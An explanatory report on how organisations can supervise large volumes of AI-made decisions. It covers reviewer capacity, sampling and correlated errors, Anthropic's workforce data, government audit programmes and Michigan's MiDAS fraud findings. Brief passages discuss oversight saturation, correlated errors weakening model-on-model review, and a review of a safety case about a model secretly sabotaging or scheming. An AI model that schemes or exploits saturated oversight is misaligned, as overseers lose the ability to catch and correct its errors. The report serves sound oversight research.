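# Supervising Large Volumes of AI-Made Decisions

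## What volume does to supervision

For decades, organisations have let software make routine decisions, such as whether to approve a card payment. AI systems now also make decisions about insurance claims, benefit cases, content removals and changes to computer code. Supervising these systems means checking their decisions, correcting the wrong ones and limiting the damage a faulty system can do before someone reviews its decisions.

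Law and official guidance mostly assign supervision to people. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect and address anomalies. NIST, the US standards agency, asks organisations in its AI risk management framework to define and document how humans oversee their systems. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that such rules assume reviewers have the capacity to examine what they approve, whatever the volume. A system that makes tens of thousands of decisions a day can easily exceed that capacity.

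### Decisions, errors and reviews

A *decision* is a system output that takes effect on a person, an account, a file or another system. Examples include a denied claim and a command that an AI agent runs on a server. An agent is a program, built around a language model, that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with the tools it has and observes the result. If a system drafts a letter and sends it automatically, the letter is a decision, but a draft that a clerk reads and rewrites is not yet one.

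An *error* is a decision that a competent reviewer with the full facts and the applicable rule would have made differently. Later events don't affect whether a decision was an error, so a bank that lends to a sound applicant has not made an error if she later loses her job. A benefits system that correctly applies the rule to a wrong date of birth has made an error, because a reviewer with the full facts would have known the right date. The *error rate*, *p*, is the share of decisions that are errors.

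Some errors come to light without any effort by the organisation. A shop that charges a customer twice for a coat will hear about it, but a shop that forgets to charge for the coat probably won't. The second mistake is a *silent error*, meaning one the organisation won't learn about unless someone looks for it. How many errors stay silent depends a good deal on the work. In software engineering, programs can test the output and errors surface quickly (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*), while in law only a qualified practitioner can tell whether an answer is right. It also depends on who benefits from the mistake, since few people complain about one in their favour.

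A person can review a decision before it takes effect (*prior review*) or afterward (*later review*). A pharmacist who checks a prescription before handing over the medicine is doing prior review. An accountant who goes through some of last quarter's paid expense claims is doing later review, which usually covers only a sample. Prior review can prevent harm entirely, but it makes every decision wait for a person. Later review avoids that delay, but it can only repair harm that is still repairable, and checking a sample doesn't help the people whose cases fall outside it.

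### The capacity condition

Both kinds of review use up the same thing, the time of people who know the rule. Let *V* be the number of decisions that need review in a period, *L* the minutes a reviewer needs to examine one of them properly, and *C* the *review capacity*, meaning the reviewer time available in that period for work of the required depth. Naito's condition for substantive review is

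*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

Naito wrote it for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit and AI makes submitting easy, and calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity. The inequality itself is hardly open to doubt, since time a reviewer spends on one case can't be spent on another. It applies just as well to an insurer whose own system produces the volume, although an insurer, unlike a patent office, can reduce that volume. Evidence is needed for the size of *L* and for what reviewers do when they get less time than that.

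When the condition holds, reviewers can read everything, but they will still miss some errors. The *detection rate*, *d*, is the share of errors in the reviewed decisions that reviewers catch. Of *V* decisions, *Vp* are errors. Reviewers catch *Vpd* of them and miss *Vp*(1 − *d*).

When the condition fails, reviewers have time for only some of the decisions. *Coverage* (*c*), the share of decisions that receive a review of the required depth, is then at most *C*/(*VL*). If reviewers choose their cases at random, they see a share *c* of the errors, so they find *cVpd* and miss *Vp*(1 − *cd*). Naito folds coverage into *d* and lets *d* fall as the load rises. Keeping the two separate is more useful to a manager, because more reviewer time improves coverage, while better reviewing improves detection. With full coverage, *c* equals 1 and the formulas reduce to the simpler pair.

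Replacing *c* by *C*/(*VL*) gives a less obvious result. The number of errors found becomes

(*C*/*L*) × *p* × *d*,

and *V* has dropped out of it. Once the reviewers are fully occupied, the number of errors they report depends on how many cases they can read, how common errors are and how good they are at spotting them. It does not depend on how many decisions the system makes. The volume can double and the weekly tally of errors will look the same as before.

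### A worked example

Suppose a system makes 50,000 decisions a day and a proper review of each takes 3 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 2,500 hours. The organisation has twenty reviewers, each of whom can do six hours of careful reading a day. Together they have 120 hours, enough to review 2,400 decisions, or 4.8% of the total. The organisation would need about 417 reviewers to cover everything.

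Suppose the system gets 0.5% of its decisions wrong, or 250 a day. A random sample of 2,400 decisions will contain about 12 of these errors, and reviewers who detect 80% of the errors they see will catch about 10. The other 240 or so will stand unless the people affected complain.

The 12 is an average, and a single day's sample may hold rather more or fewer, especially when one bad data feed or instruction causes many errors together (correlated errors). The pattern over many days is steadier. The table shows how that pattern changes when the organisation alters one or two of the numbers, with *d* kept at 80%.

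| Case | Coverage | Errors a day | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 decisions, 20 reviewers, *p* = 0.5% | 4.8% | 250 | 10 | 240 |
| Twice the decisions | 2.4% | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| Twice the reviewers | 9.6% | 250 | 19 | 231 |
| Half the error rate | 4.8% | 125 | 5 | 120 |
| Twice the decisions, half the error rate | 2.4% | 250 | 5 | 245 |
| 417 reviewers | 100% | 250 | 200 | 50 |

A manager who watches only the errors found would see no change between the first two rows, though the system makes twice as many mistakes in the second. The fifth row is more misleading, because found errors have halved, which looks like progress, while missed errors have risen slightly. Naito likewise disputes the argument that review matters less as models improve, because where single failures do severe harm, the absolute number of failures matters, and it rises whenever volume grows faster than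 the error rate falls.

Doubling the staff would catch nine or ten more errors a day and still miss 231. That is a small gain for catching individual errors, but it may be worthwhile for learning how often the system goes wrong and why, because once a cause is known, it can be removed for all 50,000 cases. Reviewers would also find more than 10 errors in 120 hours if they could tell in advance which cases were doubtful, instead of sampling at random.

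### Reading everything, quickly

An organisation with too few reviewers can leave 95% of its decisions unread, or it can ask the same twenty people to sign off on all 50,000. They would then have 8.6 seconds for each, and the organisation could truthfully say that a human had approved every decision. But its coverage, as defined above, would be close to zero, because hardly any decision would get the 3 minutes that a proper review takes.

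There is some evidence that review suffers even when time is cut less drastically. When patent examiners are promoted, their office gives them fewer hours for each application. Research that Naito cites found that after these promotions examiners search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are on average less likely to be valid. At least in this trade, the shortage of time leads to leniency, which is harder to notice than a growing pile of unread files. Patent examiners judge other people's applications rather than an AI system's output, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the direction probably does. Tired or bored reviewers also lose attention even when they have enough time.

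The figure of 3 minutes per case may be unreliable. Naito divides the work of a review into three parts. The reviewer first works out whether the statement on the screen is a fact, an inference or an opinion, which determines the standard that applies. The reviewer then judges the statement and finally responds, for example by writing a reasoned refusal or a software patch. The first part takes little work when every decision has the same form, as with claims that a system pays or denies, and more when a general-purpose agent may output anything. Planners can easily overlook the staff time needed for the last part. If each of the 10 errors found takes half an hour to correct, the corrections take 5 of the 120 hours, and the team reads 100 fewer cases.

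### Oversight saturation

Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems in which many agents interact. They prepared their framework for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in August 2026. In the symbols above, *oversight saturation* means that *VL* has reached *C*. Reviewers can then take on no more, and each further decision has to wait, pass unread or take time from another.

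Their wording also covers speed, which daily totals don't show. The twenty reviewers can read 400 cases an hour, or 2,400 a day. A system that makes 2,000 decisions a day is within that limit, but if 1,600 of them come in one hour, 1,200 are still unread when the hour ends. The last of these waits another three hours under prior review, while under later review all of them have already taken effect, and any agents they were sent to as commands have acted on them. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, for the finding that humans have fewer opportunities to step in when an agent goes wrong. An organisation therefore has to check the condition for its busiest hour as well as its average day, and either repeat the calculation as volume grows or cap the volume.

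### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

The clearest measurements of this shortage in a working organisation come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and whose staff use agents for almost everything. For *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the staff through employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, surveys and 17 long interviews. They found that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked.

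The six-to-one ratio for August covers only "interactive" work, in which an employee directs the agent. It leaves out agents running entirely on their own, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a detailed Chinese account of the study. The often-repeated finding that agent hours first passed human hours in March does include those agents. The two figures therefore measure different things, and the full ratio in August must have been higher than six to one.

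Hours of work are only a loose guide to how much there is to check, so Wilmers and colleagues also converted the agents' output into reading time. They assumed 0.75 words per token (the unit of text a model processes) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department. To read one week of their agents' output, people in marketing and communications would need 12 hours, those in legal and policy work 26, and those in finance 43, which is more than a 40-hour work week. People in engineering and research would need 424 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a full week.

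Under the capacity condition, an engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through 9.4% of the output. The share they could check is smaller, because 250 words a minute is a speed for reading prose and leaves no time to judge whether it is right. Nobody needs to read all 6.4 million words, since much of what an agent writes on the way to a result never takes effect on anything, and so is not a decision in the sense used above. But somebody has to know which words matter, and the agents are poor at indicating this. One engineer complained that a request to open a juice box arrives with the same alarm as a sliced finger.

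Agents at Anthropic also spend about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to give an instruction, confirm a result or choose the next step. Both 华尔街见闻 and the text of Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Fortune* article, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026), report the figure as a share of elapsed session time. The article's summary line gives 80% as the share of session *delays* that come from waiting, which is a different quantity.

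When human attention is short, work queues up if agents stop for a person, and output piles up unread if they carry on. The queue is much safer for a supervisor, and Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. The trend is nevertheless towards fewer stops. In an earlier study, using data from August 2025, Anthropic (2025) found that its coding agent completed about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months before. More than half of the 132 engineers and researchers in that survey said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

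For code, Wilmers and colleagues partly answer whether unread output contains more errors than people's own work. They compared code that agents wrote with code that the same employee wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and measured how much of each the company deleted or reversed within 90 days. They found no statistically significant difference, 华尔街见闻 reports. This is reassuring about errors that somebody noticed, but unnoticed errors don't lead to reversals, and more errors go unnoticed when people read less. Even at the same error rate, the total number of errors would rise, because engineers were committing five times as much code as six months earlier.

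Employees have responded by using the agents for more of what the study calls "meta-work", which covers writing standing instructions and specifications, building dashboards, and setting one agent to review another or to sort its requests. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and it reached 29% in the infrastructure group. These are shares of sessions, not of the working day. Anthropic is an extreme case because it sells the product and its staff get new models early, and Wilmers and colleagues offer it only as a possible leading indicator for other firms. An insurer with one claims system will not have 424 hours of reading per employee, but it can fail the same condition with far less, as the twenty reviewers do at 3 minutes a case.

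## How large human workforces are supervised, and what carries over

Organisations were failing the capacity condition long before they used AI. US state agencies refused unemployment benefits about 6.1 million times in the year to June 2023, according to the Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, and no agency had the staff to reread all its files. Governments, hospitals and companies have had decades to work out how to supervise decisions on this scale, and a few have measured how often the decisions are wrong. Anyone who supervises an AI system can borrow their methods, except those that depend on something people have and software lacks.

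### Supervising without reading everything

The US patent office supervises its examiners with most of the usual methods. A new examiner can't send out a decision until a senior examiner has signed it. The office later reviews a batch of the examiner's work during a trial period. After that, the examiner may sign some kinds of decision alone, and later all of them. A separate quality unit checks a random selection of finished work.

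Full review during probation is practical because it is temporary. The supervisor reads everything a beginner does for some months and then stops, assuming that later cases will resemble the early ones and that the person will stay much the same. This is usually safe with people, because a claims handler who was careful in March is unlikely to suddenly become careless in June.

*Limits on delegated authority* let a junior clerk approve payments up to, say, $5,000 and require larger ones to go to a manager. Senior staff can then spend their time on the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. This works only when the stakes are visible before the decision, and often they aren't. The sum on an invoice is easy to read, but the harm from wrongly refusing a sick person's claim depends on facts that may not be in the file. A limit on each decision also doesn't prevent small mistakes from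 adding up. A clerk who wrongly approves a $400 payment a thousand times loses $400,000 without reaching the limit.

A *second signature* requires another person to agree before a decision takes effect. If two people each miss 20% of errors independently, 4% get past both. But the second signer often works from the same file, has had the same training and trusts the first signer, in which case between 4% and 20% of errors get past both. Second signatures work better against fraud, because a dishonest clerk has to find an accomplice.

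In *random case audits*, an auditor checks a sample of cases after they have been decided. The sample must be truly random, the auditor must be able to find out what the right decision would have been, and a manager must act on the findings. Staff who know that any of their cases may be audited also have a reason to be careful with all of them. In *peer review*, people who do the same job check one another's cases. This eases the shortage of qualified reviewers, but it relies on colleagues being candid with each other when they have to keep working together.

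### Food assistance: an audit with money attached

SNAP, the US food assistance programme, has one of the largest random audits of routine decisions anywhere. States decide who qualifies and for how much. Each month, state reviewers draw a random sample of the households that receive benefits and check whether each got the right amount, and federal reviewers recheck part of the sample. The samples total about 50,000 cases a year, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute in Washington. The audit produces a *payment error rate*, which is a share of dollars, whereas *p* is a share of decisions. The rate adds overpayments and underpayments together instead of letting them cancel out.

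The US agriculture department reported a national rate of 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, for fiscal year 2025 (USDA, 2026), down slightly from 10.93% the year before (USDA, 2025). The states' own early results for 2026, which North Carolina's health department listed in August (NCDHHS, 2026), point to a further fall, to about 9.6%.

Congress requires any state with a SNAP error rate of 6% or more to file a plan to correct the causes of its errors. From October 2027, in most cases, such a state will also have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the benefits it distributes, with the share rising with the error rate. A state that distributes $1 billion a year would owe at least $50 million. All but ten states were above the threshold in 2025, according to the trade publication Grocery Dive. Iowa HHS's *Iowa's SNAP Error Rate Below 6%* (2026) reports a rate of 5.34%, so Iowa will owe nothing in fiscal year 2028.

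Sums like these give a state good reason to make fewer errors, and also to report fewer. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle federal allegations that they had biased their own reviews, and USDA published no national rate for 2015 or 2016 because it couldn't rely on the states' data. The charge may also lead to more wrongful refusals. The payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits, while USDA measures wrongful refusals separately, so an official worried about the threshold may find it safer to turn a doubtful applicant away. A company that ties a manager's bonus to the measured error rate of an AI system should expect both problems and have somebody outside the manager's team recheck part of the sample.

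### Unemployment insurance: auditing the refusals

The audit of unemployment insurance also covers denials. Federal regulation requires states to run *Benefit Accuracy Measurement* (BAM), which covers about 24,000 payments a year, according to the Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity*. The department's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* sets the sample at 360 payments a year in each of the ten smallest states and 480 in each of the others. Each state also samples 150 denials a year of each of three kinds. In a *monetary* denial, the claimant earned too little before filing the claim. In a *separation* denial, the claimant's job ended for a reason that rules out benefits, such as quitting without good cause. A *nonseparation* denial is for a later problem, such as not looking for work.

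States draw the samples every week, and independent state investigators audit them, according to the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025). For a payment, the investigator rebuilds the whole case by verifying past wages, the reason for the job loss, and the claimant's job search and availability for work, and by contacting the claimant, employers and anyone else with relevant information. For a denial, the investigator checks only the issue that led the agency to refuse the claim. A supervisor signs off on each finding, and states should complete 95% of the payment cases within 90 days.

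In the year to June 2025, states overpaid 12.65% of the $36 billion they distributed in unemployment benefits and underpaid 0.50%, according to the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity*. The federal standard is 10% for the two together. In the 2023 results, overpayments were 14.3% of benefits, and agencies were wholly or partly responsible for 3.3 percentage points of that. Claimants, employers and third parties caused the rest, for example when someone started earning again and didn't report it. Those overpayments still count as errors here.

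The denials are more useful to anyone worried about silent errors. The table gives national results for the year to June 2023. Its last column comes from *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), an analysis of the data done for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights.

| Kind of denial | Denials | Improper | Improper and still uncorrected | Share of improper denials that normal procedure could not detect |
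|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 1,430,307 | 11.26% | 9.58% | 44.67% |
| Separation | 1,406,929 | 11.05% | 9.36% | 20.74% |
| Nonseparation | 3,296,361 | 12.94% | 10.79% | 37.57% |

The investigators reviewed about 23,000 cases, fewer than 0.4% of the denials. Extrapolated to all denials, their findings suggest that states made about 743,000 improper denials and that some 624,000 of them (84%) were still uncorrected when the investigators finished, despite appeals and the agencies' own checks. Some of these claimants would have received nothing anyway, because they were ineligible on another ground or had not claimed for the week in question. In separation cases, the agencies had resolved just 2.2% of the improper denials themselves, so most of the corrections there must have come from appeals, which depend on claimants knowing how to appeal.

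The table's last column covers cases in which the agency followed its procedure and still got the answer wrong, so an auditor who checked only the procedure would pass them all. States also run cheaper audits, in which evaluators score quarterly samples of separation and nonseparation decisions. The Department of Labor expects at least 75% of decisions to score 95 points or more. These scores help train staff, but they can't replace going back to the employer to ask what happened. Similarly, someone who reviews an AI system's decisions using only the model's input can catch bad reasoning, but will miss a false entry in the data unless it looks odd.

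How thoroughly investigators check a case also affects how many errors they find. In 1991 the Department of Labor tried telephone interviews instead of visits in four states. In one state the two methods found almost the same rate of overpayment, but in the other three the telephone estimate was 60% of the in-person estimate. Telephone investigations cost about half as much, and states now conduct fewer than 1% of claimant interviews for sampled payments in person. About half the people in the denial samples give no interview at all. If the old result still holds, the published error rates are probably too low. A falling error rate can mean better decisions or less thorough audits, so it is worth recording the minutes spent on each case to tell which.

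### Peer review in radiology

Hospitals can't easily hire separate inspectors to check readings of X-rays and scans, because only radiologists can judge them. The American College of Radiology's RADPEER programme fits the checking into radiologists' normal work. A radiologist who compares a patient's new scan with an older one also scores the colleague's report on the older scan. The score records whether the two radiologists agree, and if not, whether the miss was understandable and whether it was likely to matter for the patient. Call centres have a similar routine, in which a supervisor listens to a handful of recorded calls per employee each month and marks them against a checklist.

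Routine programmes of this kind usually find disagreement in a few percent of cases, but blind rereading finds much more. In *Abdominal and Pelvic Computed Tomography (CT) Interpretation* (Abujudeh et al., 2010), three experienced radiologists reread CT scans without seeing the original reports. They disagreed in a major way with other radiologists' readings in 26% of cases, and with their own earlier readings in 32%.

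The study was small and used difficult scans, so its percentages don't apply to radiology in general, but the gap is still too wide to ignore. Part of the explanation is surely that reviewers tend to go along with a colleague's report when it is on the screen. The 32% also matters for audits, because if experts disagree with their own earlier readings this often, some of what an audit counts as error is really inconsistency in the expert judgments it uses as a standard. An organisation should therefore have two reviewers judge some of the same cases separately before it trusts the error rate either reports.

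### The effect of less time per case

The best evidence on what happens to review when time runs short comes from patent examiners. The finding that Naito relies on is from Frakes and Wasserman (2017), *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* A simple comparison of examiners with little time and examiners with plenty could easily have been misleading, because the two groups may also differ in ability or in the technology they handle.

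Frakes and Wasserman instead followed individual examiners through their promotions. The patent office expects more output from higher grades, so an examiner at the top grade has roughly half as much time for each application as one at the bottom. Examiners reach each grade at different points in their careers, so the analysis could separate the effect of promotion from that of experience. After a promotion, the same person searched less and granted more patents, and the additional patents looked weaker, judging by how foreign patent offices treated the same inventions.

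Promotion tightens an examiner's schedule, but it also raises pay and, at the upper grades, gives the examiner authority to sign alone, so some of the increase in grants may come from looser supervision. But the increase also fits the incentives of the job, since a rejection needs a search and written reasons while a grant needs much less. Reviewers of AI decisions usually face similar incentives, because they can approve a decision with one click but have to write an explanation to overrule it.

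### Many copies of one decision-maker

With human staff, mistakes partly average out. If one claims adjuster in a company of 3,000 misreads a rule, most of the others will read it correctly. An AI system that misreads a rule can misread it in every case it applies to, which makes the errors correlated.

Let *X*ᵢ be 1 if decision *i* is an error and 0 if it isn't. Each *X*ᵢ has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The number of errors in *n* decisions is the sum of the *X*ᵢ, and the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs, of which there are *n*(*n* − 1). If every pair has the same correlation *r*, each covariance is *rp*(1 − *p*). Adding up gives

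variance = *np*(1 − *p*) + *n*(*n* − 1)*rp*(1 − *p*) = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

With 10,000 decisions a day and an error rate of 1%, the expected number of errors is 100. The table shows the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) for several values of *r*. The last column gives the number of independent decisions whose error rate would vary just as much from day to day.

| Correlation *r* | Standard deviation of daily errors | Equivalent number of independent decisions |
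|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 223 | 20 |

If the errors are independent, there will be between 80 and 120 of them nearly every day. Even a correlation of 0.05 produces a very different pattern. For example, a system with that correlation could make no errors on five days out of six and 600 on the sixth. It would still average 100 a day, but a manager who looked at it during a good week would conclude that it was perfect.

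Higher volume doesn't reduce this variation. At 100,000 decisions a day, independent errors would have a standard deviation of about 3% of their expected number. With *r* at 0.05, it would be about 220%, the same as before. A random sample still gives a fair estimate for the day it comes from, whatever the correlation, but it is a poor guide to the next day, so sampling has to be continuous. Similarly, BAM samples every week because unemployment is seasonal.

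Human errors are not fully independent either, since colleagues share rules, forms and data. O'Rourke reports that in Georgia, incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in monetary denials. In California, 97% of monetary denials contained an error of some kind, and nearly three-quarters of those errors came from mishandling a single procedure, a second test based on different months of wages. The refusals in these cases were still correct. A large agency can therefore also make the same mistake thousands of times, and its difference from software is one of degree. People vary somewhat in how they apply a bad rule, and one of them may question it.

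### Shared errors between different models

Using several models from different companies, much as an employer hires people from different schools, may not fully restore independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

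Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more errors in common. The larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies, so the exact figures may have changed, but the trend gives no reason to expect models' errors to be more independent now.

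These results are mainly relevant to second signatures. They measure whether two models fail on the same question, while *r* measures whether one system's errors on different cases occur together. A buyer can't take *r* from either study, and the 0.05 above is only an illustration, but an organisation can estimate its own value from its audits. If the underlying error rate changes from day to day, and errors within a day are otherwise independent, *r* equals the variance of that daily rate divided by *p*(1 − *p*). The calculation has to allow for sampling, which makes the observed rates vary somewhat more than the underlying one. It should also use periods that include a model update or a change of data source, because shared faults are most likely to appear then.

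### Where the comparison with employees breaks down

Software lacks several things that make ordinary supervision work. It has no career at stake, so knowing that any file may be audited does not make it more careful. It can repeat a mistake thousands of times before a supervisor has finished reading the first case. It can also change overnight, when a supplier releases a new version or an engineer edits its instructions, so a good record from last month is weaker evidence of how it will perform than it would be for a person. A clerk who notices that a new form leads to every widow being rejected will probably mention it to a colleague, but an AI system will raise the problem only if it detects it and its designers have given it a way to report it.

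In other respects software is much easier to supervise. An organisation can test it before release on thousands of old cases with known answers, far more than an employer could ask a job applicant to work through. It can also rerun a case with one fact changed, such as the applicant's name, to see whether the decision changes, whereas a human adjuster would remember the first version. When someone finds a fault, the organisation can correct every copy at once, while 3,000 adjusters sent a memo would each understand it slightly differently.

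These advantages have limits. A language model may answer the same case differently on two runs, so a single rerun is weak evidence. Tests on old cases miss new situations. A faulty correction also reaches every copy at once, which is one reason to release changes in stages.

Human methods carry over unevenly. Random audits transfer best because an estimate of the error rate doesn't depend on anyone's motives, although the deterrent effect is lost. Limits on authority also transfer well because software can enforce them exactly, but AI makes decisions so quickly that the limits must cap the total as well as each decision. Probation makes sense only if it restarts after every significant change to the model, its instructions or its data. Second signatures and peer review lose most of their value when the second opinion comes from a copy of the first model, and possibly a good deal of it when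 it comes from another company's model. The size of the loss has to be measured, for instance with seeded cases.

An outside review raised a similar doubt about a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument with evidence that one of the company's models was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. One step in the argument compared the model with employees. It held that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need comparable skill for sabotage. Six reviewers spent three months examining the document, each working about one day a week. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) found no worked examples, case studies or data behind this step and described it as "an intuitive analogy". The reviewers also pointed to past software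 failures in which one faulty change passed through ordinary controls and caused enormous losses, although nobody was trying to hide anything.

Their criticism concerns sabotage rather than mistakes such as a miscalculated benefit, but it also applies to routine decisions. If a method has kept human staff in order for decades, that is a good reason to try it on an AI system, but the organisation has to use its own audits to find out whether it works there.

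## Making errors visible

Random audits can find errors that nobody has complained about, but they need skilled reviewers. Organisations also learn about errors with less effort when a customer objects, the accounts don't balance or an employee notices something odd. These signals can come from any decision, including the thousands that no reviewer has time to read. But the chance of a signal ranges from almost zero to nearly certain depending on the kind of error, so the number of errors an organisation hears about is a poor guide to the number it makes.

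### Why wrong refusals stay hidden

When an insurer pays a claim it should have refused, the payment appears in its accounts, where an auditor can find it, and the insurer has good reason to recover the money. When it refuses a claim it should have paid, the file closes and its costs look slightly lower. The insurer finds out only if the claimant objects. To object, the claimant must receive the refusal, understand it, suspect that it is wrong, know how to contest it and think the effort worthwhile. If 80% of people complete each of these five steps, only about a third of those wrongly refused will object.

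*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), points out that people may also not know that software decided their case. A claimant who assumes a specialist read the file has less reason to suspect a mistake.

A lender learns which of its borrowers repay, but never whether the applicants it rejected would have. This is the *selective labels problem*, in which the decision determines which cases have an observed outcome (a "label"). Courts that decide whether to detain defendants before trial have the same problem, since they can see whether the people they release return to court, but not whether the people they detain would have.

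Suppose a lender uses a model that approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 4% of those approved default. That record looks good whether 40% or only 5% of the 3,000 rejected applicants would have defaulted. Retraining the model on the lender's own data won't correct mistaken rejections, because the data include only people the model approved. If the model rejects everyone with a short credit history, the lender will never collect evidence that such people repay.

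A lender that rejects an applicant who would have repaid may have applied its rule correctly, in which case the rejection is not an error in the sense used here. But the lender doesn't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so a bad rule can go unnoticed for years, and it does more damage than occasional mistakes in applying a good rule.

### What a low appeal rate can hide

Managers often take a low appeal rate as a sign that decisions are sound. The table shows two systems that each refuse 10,000 claims a month. In both, the appeals body overturns 90% of the wrong refusals that reach it and upholds all the correct ones.

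| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 2,000 (20%) | 200 (2%) |
| Share of wrongly refused people who appeal | 6% | 60% |
| Share of correctly refused people who appeal | 1% | 0.8% |
| Appeals | 200 | 200 |
| Refusals overturned | 108 | 108 |
| Wrong refusals left standing | 1,892 | 92 |

A manager would see that 2% of refusals were appealed and 54% of appeals succeeded under both systems, even though system A makes ten times as many mistakes.

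To see why the figures can't separate the two, let *q* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, *b* the share of correctly refused people who appeal, and *d* the appeals body's detection rate. Then

appeal rate = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

overturn rate = *dqa* / [*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*].

The organisation can observe the two quantities on the left, but there are four unknowns, so it can't work out *q* from appeals alone. It could find *q* by auditing a random sample of refusals, as US states do for unemployment benefits.

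The formula also shows that appeals can fall while the number of wrong refusals stays the same, for example if a new letter is so confusing that *a* drops by half. A manager with a target of fewer appeals can therefore meet it by making letters harder to understand.

### Michigan's fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

For almost two years, Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system that hid errors in nearly every way possible. The software, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), searched for fraud among people who had received benefits, decided their cases and began collecting the money. It used fixed decision trees that the agency had written, and was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

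A second opinion in the same lawsuit, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020), describes the steps. MiDAS compared the benefits a person had claimed with the wages that employers had reported. People claimed benefits by the week, but many employers reported wages only by the quarter, so MiDAS divided those quarterly totals equally among the 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and then claimed benefits. MiDAS would have treated her as earning $500 every week, including the eight when she had no work.

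MiDAS then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. Three of the eight answers offered for the second question, including "I needed the money", led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the person had answered no to the first. Failing to reply within 10 days (14 for people who used paper mail) also led to a finding of fraud. Michigan law requires intent for fraud, but the software had no way to establish it.

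The penalty could be four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, owed $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. If a person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then had the person's tax refunds intercepted. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages.

Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched claims going back six years, so it often wrote to people who had stopped receiving benefits and had no reason to check their online accounts. Those who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email that told them to look at the account but didn't mention fraud. Paper letters went to the last address on file, and when the post office returned them, MiDAS kept using the same address.

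People who did receive the letters had trouble understanding them. An older form included a warning that ignoring the form would lead to a fraud finding, but the agency removed the warning from the new one, against the advice of its own consultant. The agency sent the finding in two notices that had the same title and form number but different contents and often different case numbers. Neither gave the agency's reasons for thinking the person had acted on purpose.

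The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes two men who contested their findings. Teddy Broe's notices went to an online account he no longer used, so he missed them and appealed about nine months after the finding, past the 30-day limit. The agency seized his tax refunds the next month. Grant Bauserman protested in time, but the agency still took his refund in June 2015 and didn't cancel the finding until that September, almost ten months after making it. The agency eventually agreed that it had been wrong in both cases and returned the money.

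Under these rules, the agency treated a failure to respond as proof of guilt. People who had never heard of the accusation didn't appeal, so the mistake stayed hidden.

### What Michigan's reviews found

Michigan's unemployment agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. The best-known result, that 93% were wrong, comes from the first batch, in which reviewers overturned 20,965 of 22,427 findings (Associated Press, 2017). FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, attributes the 93% figure to the agency itself. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final count, with a lower rate for a larger group.

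| Findings reviewed | Number | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, first batch (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Decided by computer, final count (2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator (2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

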